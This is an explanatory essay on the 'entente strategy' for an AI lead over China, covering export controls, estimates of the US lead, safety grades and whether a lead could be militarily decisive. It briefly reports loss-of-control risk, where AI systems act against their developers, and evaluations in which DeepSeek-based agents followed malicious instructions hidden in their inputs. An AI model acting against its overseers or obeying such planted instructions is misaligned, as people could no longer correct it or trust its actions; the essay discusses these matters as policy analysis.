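# The entente strategy toward China in AI, and whether it accelerates an arms race

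## What is the entente strategy and where did it come from?

The entente strategy is a proposal for how democracies should handle the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence. A group of democracies centred on the United States would get clearly ahead of China in AI, keep China from buying the chips that AI needs, use its lead to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that side with it. The name entered public debate in October 2024 through *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Critics responded within the month that the strategy would push China to develop AI faster and tempt both sides to skimp on safety.

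### What the contest is over

Amodei dislikes the common term AGI (artificial general intelligence) and prefers "powerful AI", by which he means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields. It can use a computer as a remote employee would, and it can finish jobs that take days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can control robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. The number of copies matters most for strategy. The machines that trained the model could run millions of instances of it, each working at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If only one state had this, the advantage would be more like gaining a second population of scientists and officers than a better fighter jet.

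A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training one and running it for users both take compute, the computing power that advanced chips supply. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* gives a rough illustration of why compute matters so much. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Engineers keep finding cheaper ways to reach the same score, but he says companies spend the savings on smarter models, so the demand for chips does not fall. Much of the entente strategy rests on the fact that chips are physical objects, which few firms can make and which a government can stop at a border.

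In this debate, a "lead" usually means the number of months one side's best models take to match the other's. The word can also mean an advantage in chips, and the two leads can be very different in size. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, puts American models at least several months ahead. It also cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026.

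### The plan, step by step

The proposal takes up two paragraphs in the essay's section on peace and governance. Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but he sees no strong reason why it should favour democracy or peace. It can help either side in a conflict, and it is good at propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats use most. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.

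The coalition starts by securing its own chip supply chain, which no single country controls: Nvidia designs chips in the United States, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. It scales quickly, training larger models on more chips, and sooner. It also blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. A delay can be enough, because Amodei asks only for a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one".

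Once the coalition has the advantage, its stick is military superiority built on AI, and its carrot is a share in what powerful AI produces, offered to a growing number of countries. Amodei loosely compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953, under which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology if they kept it peaceful. The coalition asks for considerably more in return, because countries that want the benefits must support its strategy of promoting democracy.

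As more of the world joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain as everyone else. They would stop competing with the democracies, receive the benefits, and avoid a fight with a stronger opponent. The most hopeful outcome is an "eternal 1991", named for the year the Soviet Union dissolved, when the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's forecast of a final victory for liberal democracy looked plausible. Amodei hedged almost every step of this plan. He called it his current guess and thought it would need close cooperation between companies and governments, as well as "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the balance of carrot and stick.

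Amodei describes what the holdouts do once they face a coalition too strong to resist, but not what they do in the years before, when they can see the lead coming and still have time to act. The physicist Max Tegmark challenged him on this point in *The Hopium Wars*, his October 2024 reply. He read "scaling quickly" as a euphemism for racing to build AGI, and he thought it virtually certain that China would race too.

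### Where the idea came from

In a footnote, Amodei wrote that the name was the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, a research institute that has advised the American government on strategy since the early Cold War. He said the paper set out roughly the strategy he was describing. Two years later, no RAND paper with that title seems to have appeared. Tegmark named both RAND and Amodei as sources of the term, and other readers may well have assumed that a full study supported Amodei's two paragraphs, but if one exists, outsiders have been unable to check it.

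RAND's later work does not fill that gap. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, laid out six archetypal strategies to help Americans think about the choice. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, proposed making the United States resilient whatever course AI takes, and said explicitly that this was not a strategy for winning the race. *Infinite Potential*, a report by Predd, Chessen and Smith on a policy exercise, uses "entente" in the opposite sense. Participants who worried most about safety were ready to give up some advantage over China to reach an entente *with* China. History supports either use, since the Entente Cordiale of 1904 settled disputes between two old rivals, Britain and France, a decade before they fought as allies.

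Proposals to secure the AI supply chain, deny inputs to China and build a coalition of allies predate Amodei's essay by more than three years. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, delivered its final report in March 2021. The commissioners urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, coordinate export controls on chipmaking machines with the Netherlands and Japan, and organise allies into a technology coalition. But they treated AI mainly as a general military and economic technology, and did not build their plan around Amodei's "country of geniuses" arriving within a few years.

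Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, a series of essays in which he expected AI systems to take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of strategic thinking about AI, quotes his conclusion that during such rapid improvement "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Aschenbrenner also wanted a coalition of democracies to develop the technology and make an offer modelled on Atoms for Peace to countries outside it. Amodei also used the Atoms for Peace comparison four months later. He may have taken it from Aschenbrenner, or both men may have picked it up from conversations in Washington and San Francisco at the time.

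The two differed on how much AI would speed up its own development. In another footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei granted that AI would probably help to build better AI, but he expected the effect to be smaller than people imagined because experiments, data and institutions would limit it. His case for a lead did not then depend on an intelligence explosion, though his later versions rely much more on self-improvement.

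### American dominance and trade

Amodei's entente strategy would give the lead in AI to a coalition that exists partly to spread democracy. People often confuse the strategy with a plain bid for American supremacy. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of such policies, quotes the plan's statement that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". It also notes that a congressional commission on China called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Action Plan mentions allies, but an American government could pursue either policy without giving them any say or caring whether other countries become more democratic.

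Allies also have bargaining power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a comparison of possible institutions for AI, lists what they could withhold from a US-only project: the Dutch and East Asian parts of the chip supply chain, British and Canadian talent, and cheap energy in Canada, France and Scandinavia. Without these, the American project would lose ground to China.

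In practice the two positions are hard to tell apart. In the favourable future that Anthropic sketched for 2028, every frontier laboratory is American, and the allies supply chips, buy American AI and help to set the rules. A White House that wanted only national dominance could accept all of that.

The entente strategy is easier to distinguish from competition in trade. Some American officials and chip companies want to sell as widely as possible, including to China, so that the world comes to depend on an American "tech stack" of chips and software. They would measure success by market share. Amodei has compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. The entente strategy involves deliberately giving up sales to China, but trade with other countries is still part of it. Anthropic lists global distribution as one of four fronts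 of the competition, alongside domestic adoption, political resilience and the intelligence of the models, which it ranks as the most important.

### How Amodei and Anthropic restated it

Amodei first restated the strategy in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the American frontier at a lower cost. He narrowed the strategy to chip controls, which he said would decide whether 2026 and 2027 brought a "bipolar" world, with powerful AI in both countries, or a "unipolar" one, in which only the United States and its allies had it. He also argued that a temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI systems can help to make smarter AI systems. In a footnote, he softened the 2024 bargain, writing that the aim was to keep authoritarian countries from military dominance and that China should have the benefits in science and medicine like everyone else.

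In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei added limits on the democracies themselves. He wrote that they should arm themselves with AI, but he ruled out using it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. He also listed democratic governments and AI companies, including his own, as possible abusers of the technology. He now hoped the coalition would "contain" autocracies, rather than win them over as he had hoped in 2024.

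Anthropic's May 2026 paper put the lead at 12 to 24 months by 2028 and added distillation as a second channel to close. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, cheaply copying part of its ability. The company objected to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and preferred to speak of an ongoing contest.

In June 2026, Amodei changed his position on domestic safety. He had previously asked that companies disclose their tests, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he asked for binding tests, modeled on aviation, and for the government to have the power to block a dangerous release. In 2024 Tegmark had raised, and set aside, the question of whether "scaling quickly" was an excuse to escape regulation. Amodei's request for regulation weakens that suspicion, though Anthropic still stands to gain commercially from any policy that holds back its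 Chinese competitors. By September 2026 Amodei was calling on the whole industry to pace itself, which is hard to reconcile with the strategy's call to scale quickly.

### Faster than what, and by whose effort?

An arms race is a competitive build-up in which each side's effort is partly a response to the other's. Ordinary competition can look the same, with spending that climbs every year and rivals who watch each other closely. The difference is in how one side would react if the other stopped. If every Chinese laboratory closed tomorrow and American companies kept spending nearly as much because customers pay for better models, then most of the American effort would be ordinary competition. Amodei took a similar view in 2024, when he wrote that market forces drive the basic development of AI and make it seem inevitable.

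Whether the entente strategy accelerates a race therefore depends on the baseline. One baseline is a world with the same companies and the same profits but no coalition and no export controls. Chinese laboratories could then buy all the American chips they could afford, and might well move faster than they do now. Another is a world in which both governments hold back. Tegmark proposed that each country adopt safety standards out of self-interest and keep AGI off the market until someone can show how to control it. Compared with that, almost any attempt to gain a lead would accelerate the race. People who disagree about the strategy can have different baselines in mind without noticing.

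The answer also depends on whose effort is meant, and on whether the question is about effort or speed. The strategy might speed up American companies, since it calls for them to scale. It might also spur on the Chinese state, or Chinese laboratories, which have commercial reasons of their own. A state can try harder and still progress more slowly. If export controls are effective, Beijing may spend heavily on domestic chips while its laboratories train smaller models than they would have with Nvidia's. Anthropic points out that China's Made in China 2025 programme and its national chip fund began years before the American controls, so the controls cannot have caused either, though they may have enlarged both.

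A race can also speed up without anyone spending more if developers cut the time they give to testing. Critics worry most about this kind of acceleration because it could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot correct. Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race" because everyone loses, no matter who builds uncontrollable AI first. Amodei also includes loss of control among the four risks for which he wants mandatory tests, and Anthropic warns that companies in a close race would feel pressure to release models without prudent precautions. Tegmark thinks that pursuing a lead uses up the time needed for safety work, while Anthropic thinks that a comfortable lead would provide that time.

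## Why do its advocates say democracies need a lead?

Amodei and Anthropic have never set out their case for a lead as a list, but their writings contain five premises:

1. Powerful AI will shift the balance of power between states.
2. An authoritarian state could use it to automate repression at home and to coerce other countries.
3. China will build it whatever the democracies do.
4. A comfortable lead would give the democracies time for safety work.
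5. A lead would give them bargaining power with Beijing.

Someone can fear powerful AI in the hands of authoritarian governments and still reject the entente strategy. That fear justifies seeking a lead only if China will pursue powerful AI regardless of what democracies do, and only if the leader uses the time it gains well.

### Power abroad and repression at home

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines his "country of geniuses" as 50 million people who appear somewhere in the world around 2027. He thinks that if one country's military controlled them and nobody else had an equivalent, it would consistently outwit other countries, since only comparable AI could match its drones or stop its cyberattacks. He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side, because powerful AI might find ways to track submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches.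 He concedes that these methods may prove infeasible, and whether any lead could be that decisive is a separate dispute.

The best evidence so far comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Mythos Preview to selected partners only. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of safety grades from a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, Mythos found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks, some for less than $50 a run. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to attack American infrastructure before anyone else had one. That seems right. Early access also helped defenders. The makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.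 A lead of a few months can evidently matter, though this is a more modest claim than the one that a lead would produce an unbeatable army.

Advocates argue that AI could make repression easier because dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, whereas AI does not need to be persuaded or paid. Amodei imagines a model that reads everyone's messages and lists the people who disagree with the government, including those who never said so outright. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data widely, and to China's exports of such tools to other autocracies.

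The danger is real, but a lead reduces it less than the argument requires. A good enough model would let Beijing watch its own citizens, even if other countries had better ones. Even in the future Anthropic hopes for, China matches America's 2028 models in 2029 or 2030. Amodei accepts that rival blocs with equal AI could each still repress their own people, and he thinks this may be the default outcome inside China. A lead might protect Taiwan from coercion, but it would mostly just delay AI-enabled repression in Xinjiang unless the coalition used its leverage on behalf of people there.

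### Would China build it anyway?

Amodei argues that if every company in the democracies stopped developing AI, the authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he sees no way to persuade them to stop. Anthropic adds that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that only China and the United States have well-funded laboratories pursuing frontier AI. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is reportedly developing a rival to Mythos (Semafor, *China's AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US*, 2026).

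American companies have also been pushing ahead, so all of this evidence shows how Chinese firms behave when they have a leader to chase, but not much about what they would do if the leader slowed down. Nobody has offered to test this by slowing down first. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said in 2026 that they could support a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify.

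The premise is also in tension with Anthropic's account of how Chinese laboratories keep up. Anthropic says they use smuggled American chips and chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and distil American models. If so, a halt to American frontier development would leave them no new American models to distil. China would probably still build powerful AI, but more slowly, perhaps much more slowly. Defenders of the premise can answer that even a slow rival would overtake a country that had stopped for good. That is a strong argument against a permanent American halt but a weak one against a six-month slowdown.

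### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic worked the case out most fully in its May 2026 paper, which describes two versions of 2028.

In the first scenario, Washington has stopped most chip smuggling, cut off China's access to foreign data centres, tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment and made distillation much harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. This lead deters aggression and attracts allies and talent, which further strengthens the coalition, and Beijing has good reasons to cooperate on AI governance and trade.

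In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models trail by only a few months, and that lead hardly helps the democracies because China adopts AI faster across its economy and armed forces. Chinese military hackers get deeper into foreign infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba win over much of the developing world with cheap data centres running models that are good enough.

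In this second future, China is close but not ahead, and Anthropic thinks a close race is dangerous in itself. It fears that companies would feel pressure to cut their testing short and that governments would hesitate to regulate in case they fell behind. Critics of racing see the same danger but want both sides to slow down.

The lead Anthropic describes is much larger than the present one. In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, estimated the lead at six to nine months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports his estimate alongside Stanford's AI Index, which suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found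 the model similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December.

If the American lead is six months in mid-2026, it will reach 18 months by mid-2028 only if the best Chinese model at that point matches the American frontier of December 2026. Chinese laboratories would then have taken two years to make the progress that American ones made in one, which is half the American pace. A 12-month lead, the bottom of Anthropic's range, would require them to move at three-quarters of the American pace, which looks attainable if the controls work well. A 24-month lead, the top of the range, would require them to slow to a quarter of the American pace, close to a standstill by comparison.

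Anthropic varies only American policy between the two futures. It includes no third future in which the democracies use their lead to slow down or the two governments agree on limits. Nobody loses control of an AI system in either future, and in the first, Beijing does nothing drastic as it watches the gap widen.

### How careful are Chinese laboratories?

Which country leads matters more for safety if Chinese developers are less careful than American ones, and Anthropic offers two main pieces of evidence that they are. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A DeepSeek model also complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

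The percentages come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The 94% figure is for R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, when tested with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. CAISI also used R1-0528 to build agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, and hid malicious instructions in the material they handled. These agents followed the instructions 12 times as often as agents built on frontier American models.

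CAISI's test setup complicates the comparison. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on local machines, so it did not test any filters on DeepSeek's own online service. CAISI describes a similar asymmetry in its 2026 tests, where it used American models through online services with their developers' safeguards switched on, but downloaded the Chinese models and hosted them itself. This is a reasonable way to measure the danger of misuse, because a criminal can download the weights too, but a poorer measure of how much care a company takes. Hosting probably does not explain the whole gap, because OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the four American models in the 2025 test, also has open weights, and TechRepublic gives a range of only 5 to 12% for the American models.

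The newer results are mixed. CAISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when testers used it as an agent on ten exploit-building tasks without stating a malicious purpose. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, but many more than American models. These tests differ from the 2025 ones, so they do not establish a trend, but the 94% figure is a poor summary of Chinese models in general. CAISI adds that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals, however strong they are.

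The origin of the 3-in-13 count is unclear, and a count like that depends heavily on which companies are included. A company that publishes no results may still run tests. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* cites an unnamed source who said that DeepSeek does test internally, and notes that Chinese firms do not announce such findings. CAICT, a state-linked research institute, has tested Chinese models and found high risks, but it anonymised most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. So some testing happens, but outsiders mostly cannot check it, which may make it little better than no testing for an American official deciding whether to trust a Chinese laboratory.

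Promises have not helped much either. Developers from several countries signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and Chinese firms later made very similar ones at home. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had kept the commitments and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies in 2026. The table gives each company's overall score out of 4.3 and two of its six subject grades. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for keeping control of very capable AI.

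| Company | Home | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F |
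| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F |

The three strongest American companies have much better safety grades than any Chinese company, which supports Anthropic's argument. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is larger than the gap between Anthropic and Z.ai, so how carefully AI is developed under an American lead depends on which company holds it. The three Chinese companies' grades may also be too high, because they largely reflect Chinese regulation and none of the three had published a full safety framework.

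The leading developers are not fully open either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on their commitments to share test results, and Anthropic came first with 77%. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

Chinese practice is also changing. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tests frontier models, has covered a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The newsletter's main finding in May 2026 was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

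### Can a country spend its lead on safety?

Amodei calls the lead a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. He wants to gain it by denying China chips, which in principle doesn't require American companies to move faster. This version of the strategy is therefore the least open to the charge that it accelerates an arms race.

Suppose the leading American developer stops improving its models for 12 months to complete a safety programme, while everyone else advances at the leader's former pace. Its lead then shrinks by a month for each month of safety work. If the best Chinese laboratory starts 3 months behind, it draws level after 3 months and is 9 months ahead by the end. If it starts 18 months behind, the American developer still leads by 6 months when the programme ends. On these numbers Anthropic is right that a large lead makes room for caution, although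 a 12-month lead, the bottom of its range, would be used up entirely.

If the leader also has an American competitor 2 months behind it, that competitor takes first place 2 months into the safety programme. By the end of the programme, the competitor is 10 months ahead with a model that has had none of the safety work. The Chinese laboratory is still 16 months behind this competitor, so the United States has kept nearly all of its lead but used none of it for safety. A developer acting alone can delay for safety work only as long as the smaller of its leads over its American and Chinese rivals, here 2 months, without losing first place. Stricter export controls could raise the national lead to 30 months without changing that limit.

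Slowing down instead of stopping helps only a little. Two years at half speed uses up the same 12 months of lead, and the competitor catches up after 4 months instead of 2. If the controls also held Chinese laboratories to half the American pace, an 18-month lead would shrink only to 12 months during the programme, and even a 3-month lead would last 6 months, but the American competitor is not subject to these controls.

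The United States can therefore use its lead only if American companies slow down together. Amodei recognises this, and says that a common legal framework of industry standards and regulation should govern the race among companies in democracies. In the same essay he complains that American policymakers had largely rejected both chip controls and sensible regulation. His plan needs both, because chip controls alone would widen the country's lead without slowing the race among its own companies.

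### What developers have done with their leads

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models grow more dangerous. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and that some companies made the promise depend on competitors' behaviour.

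Such changes can be defended. Amodei had written in January that Anthropic's voluntary rules often drew lines that seemed important beforehand and silly afterwards. But a pledge that applies only when a company has a significant lead will seldom apply when its nearest rival is 2 months behind. A larger lead over China would probably not have saved these promises, since the American companies would still have been competing with each other.

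The record on delaying releases is better. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 and released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, only in June, so it did use some of its lead to protect others. A company that delays a release loses revenue but can keep training its next model, so it gives up less than it would by pausing development.

Within days of Fable 5's release in June, the Commerce Department ordered it suspended under an export-control directive, citing national security. Anthropic had predicted that governments would be reluctant to restrain their own companies with China close behind, but the US government did so in the same month that Sacks estimated the US lead at well under a year. This is only modest evidence against the prediction, because the government may have wanted to keep the model from foreigners as much as to make it safe.

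### Does a lead buy a better bargain?

Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage in AI capability. It also calls a lead a prerequisite for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. The reasoning, as in other negotiations, is that the stronger party has more to offer, so the weaker one has more to gain from a deal.

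Beijing and Washington launched an AI dialogue in May 2026, although most estimates put the American lead at only months. Advocates can reasonably reply that American capability helped bring the dialogue about. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) describes Chinese authors who cited Mythos as evidence that the risks of advanced AI had become a global problem.

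A large lead might well help Washington extract concessions on trade or on China's use of AI. But a government with an 18-month lead may see little reason to sign a mutual limit on AI development, because the country furthest ahead would have to give up the most.

### Is the risk worth taking, and who gains?

Critics such as Tegmark think that losing control of AI could be worse than an authoritarian victory. Suppose, for illustration, that seeking the lead cuts the chance of authoritarian domination by 10 percentage points but raises the chance of losing control by 2. Seeking the lead is then worthwhile only if losing control is less than five times as bad as authoritarian domination. Someone who expects loss of control to mean human extinction may think it is far more than five times as bad, since people can outlive a tyranny.

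Amodei would dispute both the numbers and the ratio. He considers loss of control a real risk but rejects the view that it is inevitable or even probable, and he fears that nobody could ever overthrow a dictatorship armed with powerful AI. He might add that a careless Chinese laboratory could also lose control, so holding China back could reduce both dangers. That reply is the strongest, but it depends on the leader being more careful than the laboratory it holds back and using its lead to take more time on safety. Amodei admits that taking time to build AI safely is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead.

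Two of the policies in Anthropic's May 2026 paper, action against distillation and support for American AI exports, would protect the company's products and widen its market. The third, stricter chip controls, would mostly hurt chipmakers and Chinese laboratories. But Anthropic has also asked for regulation that would bind it, and the Future of Life Institute records that it gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The institute's reviewers still criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in the American campaign against Iran.

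## Could a lead in AI be decisive, and how might a rival respond to one?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, people who think AI could provide one usually believe that past a certain point the leader could keep or widen the gap indefinitely. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

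*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) criticizes racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field. It argues that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power such as China only if it undermined that country's ability to threaten credible retaliation. If AI instead spreads gradually through the economy, as machines did in the Industrial Revolution, the leading state would not necessarily gain such an advantage.

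Whether a lead is decisive therefore depends on how long it lasts and how long the leader needs to turn better models into forces that can disarm or coerce a rival. A six-month lead cannot be decisive if that takes five years, unless the lead grows in the meantime.

### From better models to military power

Cyberattack is the quickest way to turn a lead in AI into a decisive advantage, because it needs no new factories. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, its American counterpart, tested several models on a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes an attack of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The best American models completed 28.5 steps on average. But nobody was defending the network, there was no penalty for setting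 off an alarm, and the designers had made sure the attack could be completed.

An attacker would have none of that help against the systems that launch nuclear missiles. A leader trying to disable a rival's missiles would also have to rely on an attack it had never tested on the real target, because a test could reveal the flaw that the attack exploits. The rival could keep its launch systems disconnected from outside networks and give submarine crews standing orders in case they lost contact with home.

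Powerful AI could also speed up weapons research, but new designs still have to go through testing, production and training. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) illustrates the delay with the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines, on which work formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The class will serve until late in the century. If AI makes science much faster, according to the paper, an adversary may find ways to defeat such systems sooner than their owner can modify them. But the delay also hampers an attacker who needs new hardware, and the follower's deterrent already exists.

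Autonomous forces might turn a lead into military strength sooner, because a better model could improve drones that an army already owns. A leading country with such forces might win a conventional war over Taiwan. It would still need many drones, and China makes most of the world's commercial ones, so an American lead in models would face China's advantage in manufacturing. The loser would also keep its nuclear weapons, unless the autonomous forces could disable them. *Against racing to AGI* warns that such forces might knock out command centres and the weapons themselves, fast enough to endanger a country's ability to strike back.

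The same paper notes that AI could make warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to find. Finding most of them would not be enough to disarm a rival. Suppose a follower has 300 nuclear weapons and the leader can destroy each one with 99% reliability, independently of the rest. On average three would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. At 99.9% reliability, that chance would still be only 74%. But the losses might not be independent. One flaw in a shared command system could disable many weapons at once, so an attack on command systems may be a greater danger than better submarine hunting.

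A follower that saw the threat coming could build more missiles, move them more often, or prepare to launch at the first warning. It could also automate its retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) gives the case for systems like the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, which help ensure a response even if a first strike cripples the chain of command. It also gives the opposing case, that automation in nuclear systems is highly dangerous and would probably make war more likely. A false alarm could start a nuclear war before anyone had time to question it. The leader could therefore end up less safe even if it made real technical progress against its rival's deterrent.

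The leading state would also need the political will to act. Its government would be risking its own cities on an estimate, perhaps made by an AI model, that almost none of the rival's nuclear weapons would survive an attack. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and never used it to disarm the Soviet Union by force. A state with a lead in AI could still win a regional war or expose a rival's secrets, either of which would be very valuable. For the lead to be decisive, the state would probably have to defeat several independent parts of its rival's nuclear deterrent at once, before the rival could adapt.

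### How large is the lead?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single capability index, which it uses to compare Chinese models with American ones and open-weight models with closed ones. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between China and the US. CAISI (2026) ran its own evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a comparison by UK AISI, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only cyber ability.

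| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| NDTV, on UK AISI's results | Chinese open-weight models, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
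| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the American lead depend heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because it committed to its tests in advance and included two that developers could not have trained on.

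CAISI's method also helps to explain why some comparisons show almost no gap. It borrows a technique from school exams, called item response theory, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success depends on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek solves a hard task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time. The gap nearly disappears on easy tasks that DeepSeek already solves 99% of the time. The test results fit this pattern, with DeepSeek scoring 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on one set of mathematics problems, but 46% to 79% on a test of abstract reasoning.

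A small difference in benchmark scores can hide a lead of many months, so it would be a mistake to read much into the 3% gap that Bloomberg Intelligence found, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. On the benchmark behind that figure, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4.

Researchers disagree more about the trend than about the size of the gap. UK AISI estimated a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and on its figures China is catching up. CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that it has stayed fairly steady on an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could reach nine months as developers block distillation and Washington tightens chip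 rules. It reports Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which moved Chinese models down a little.

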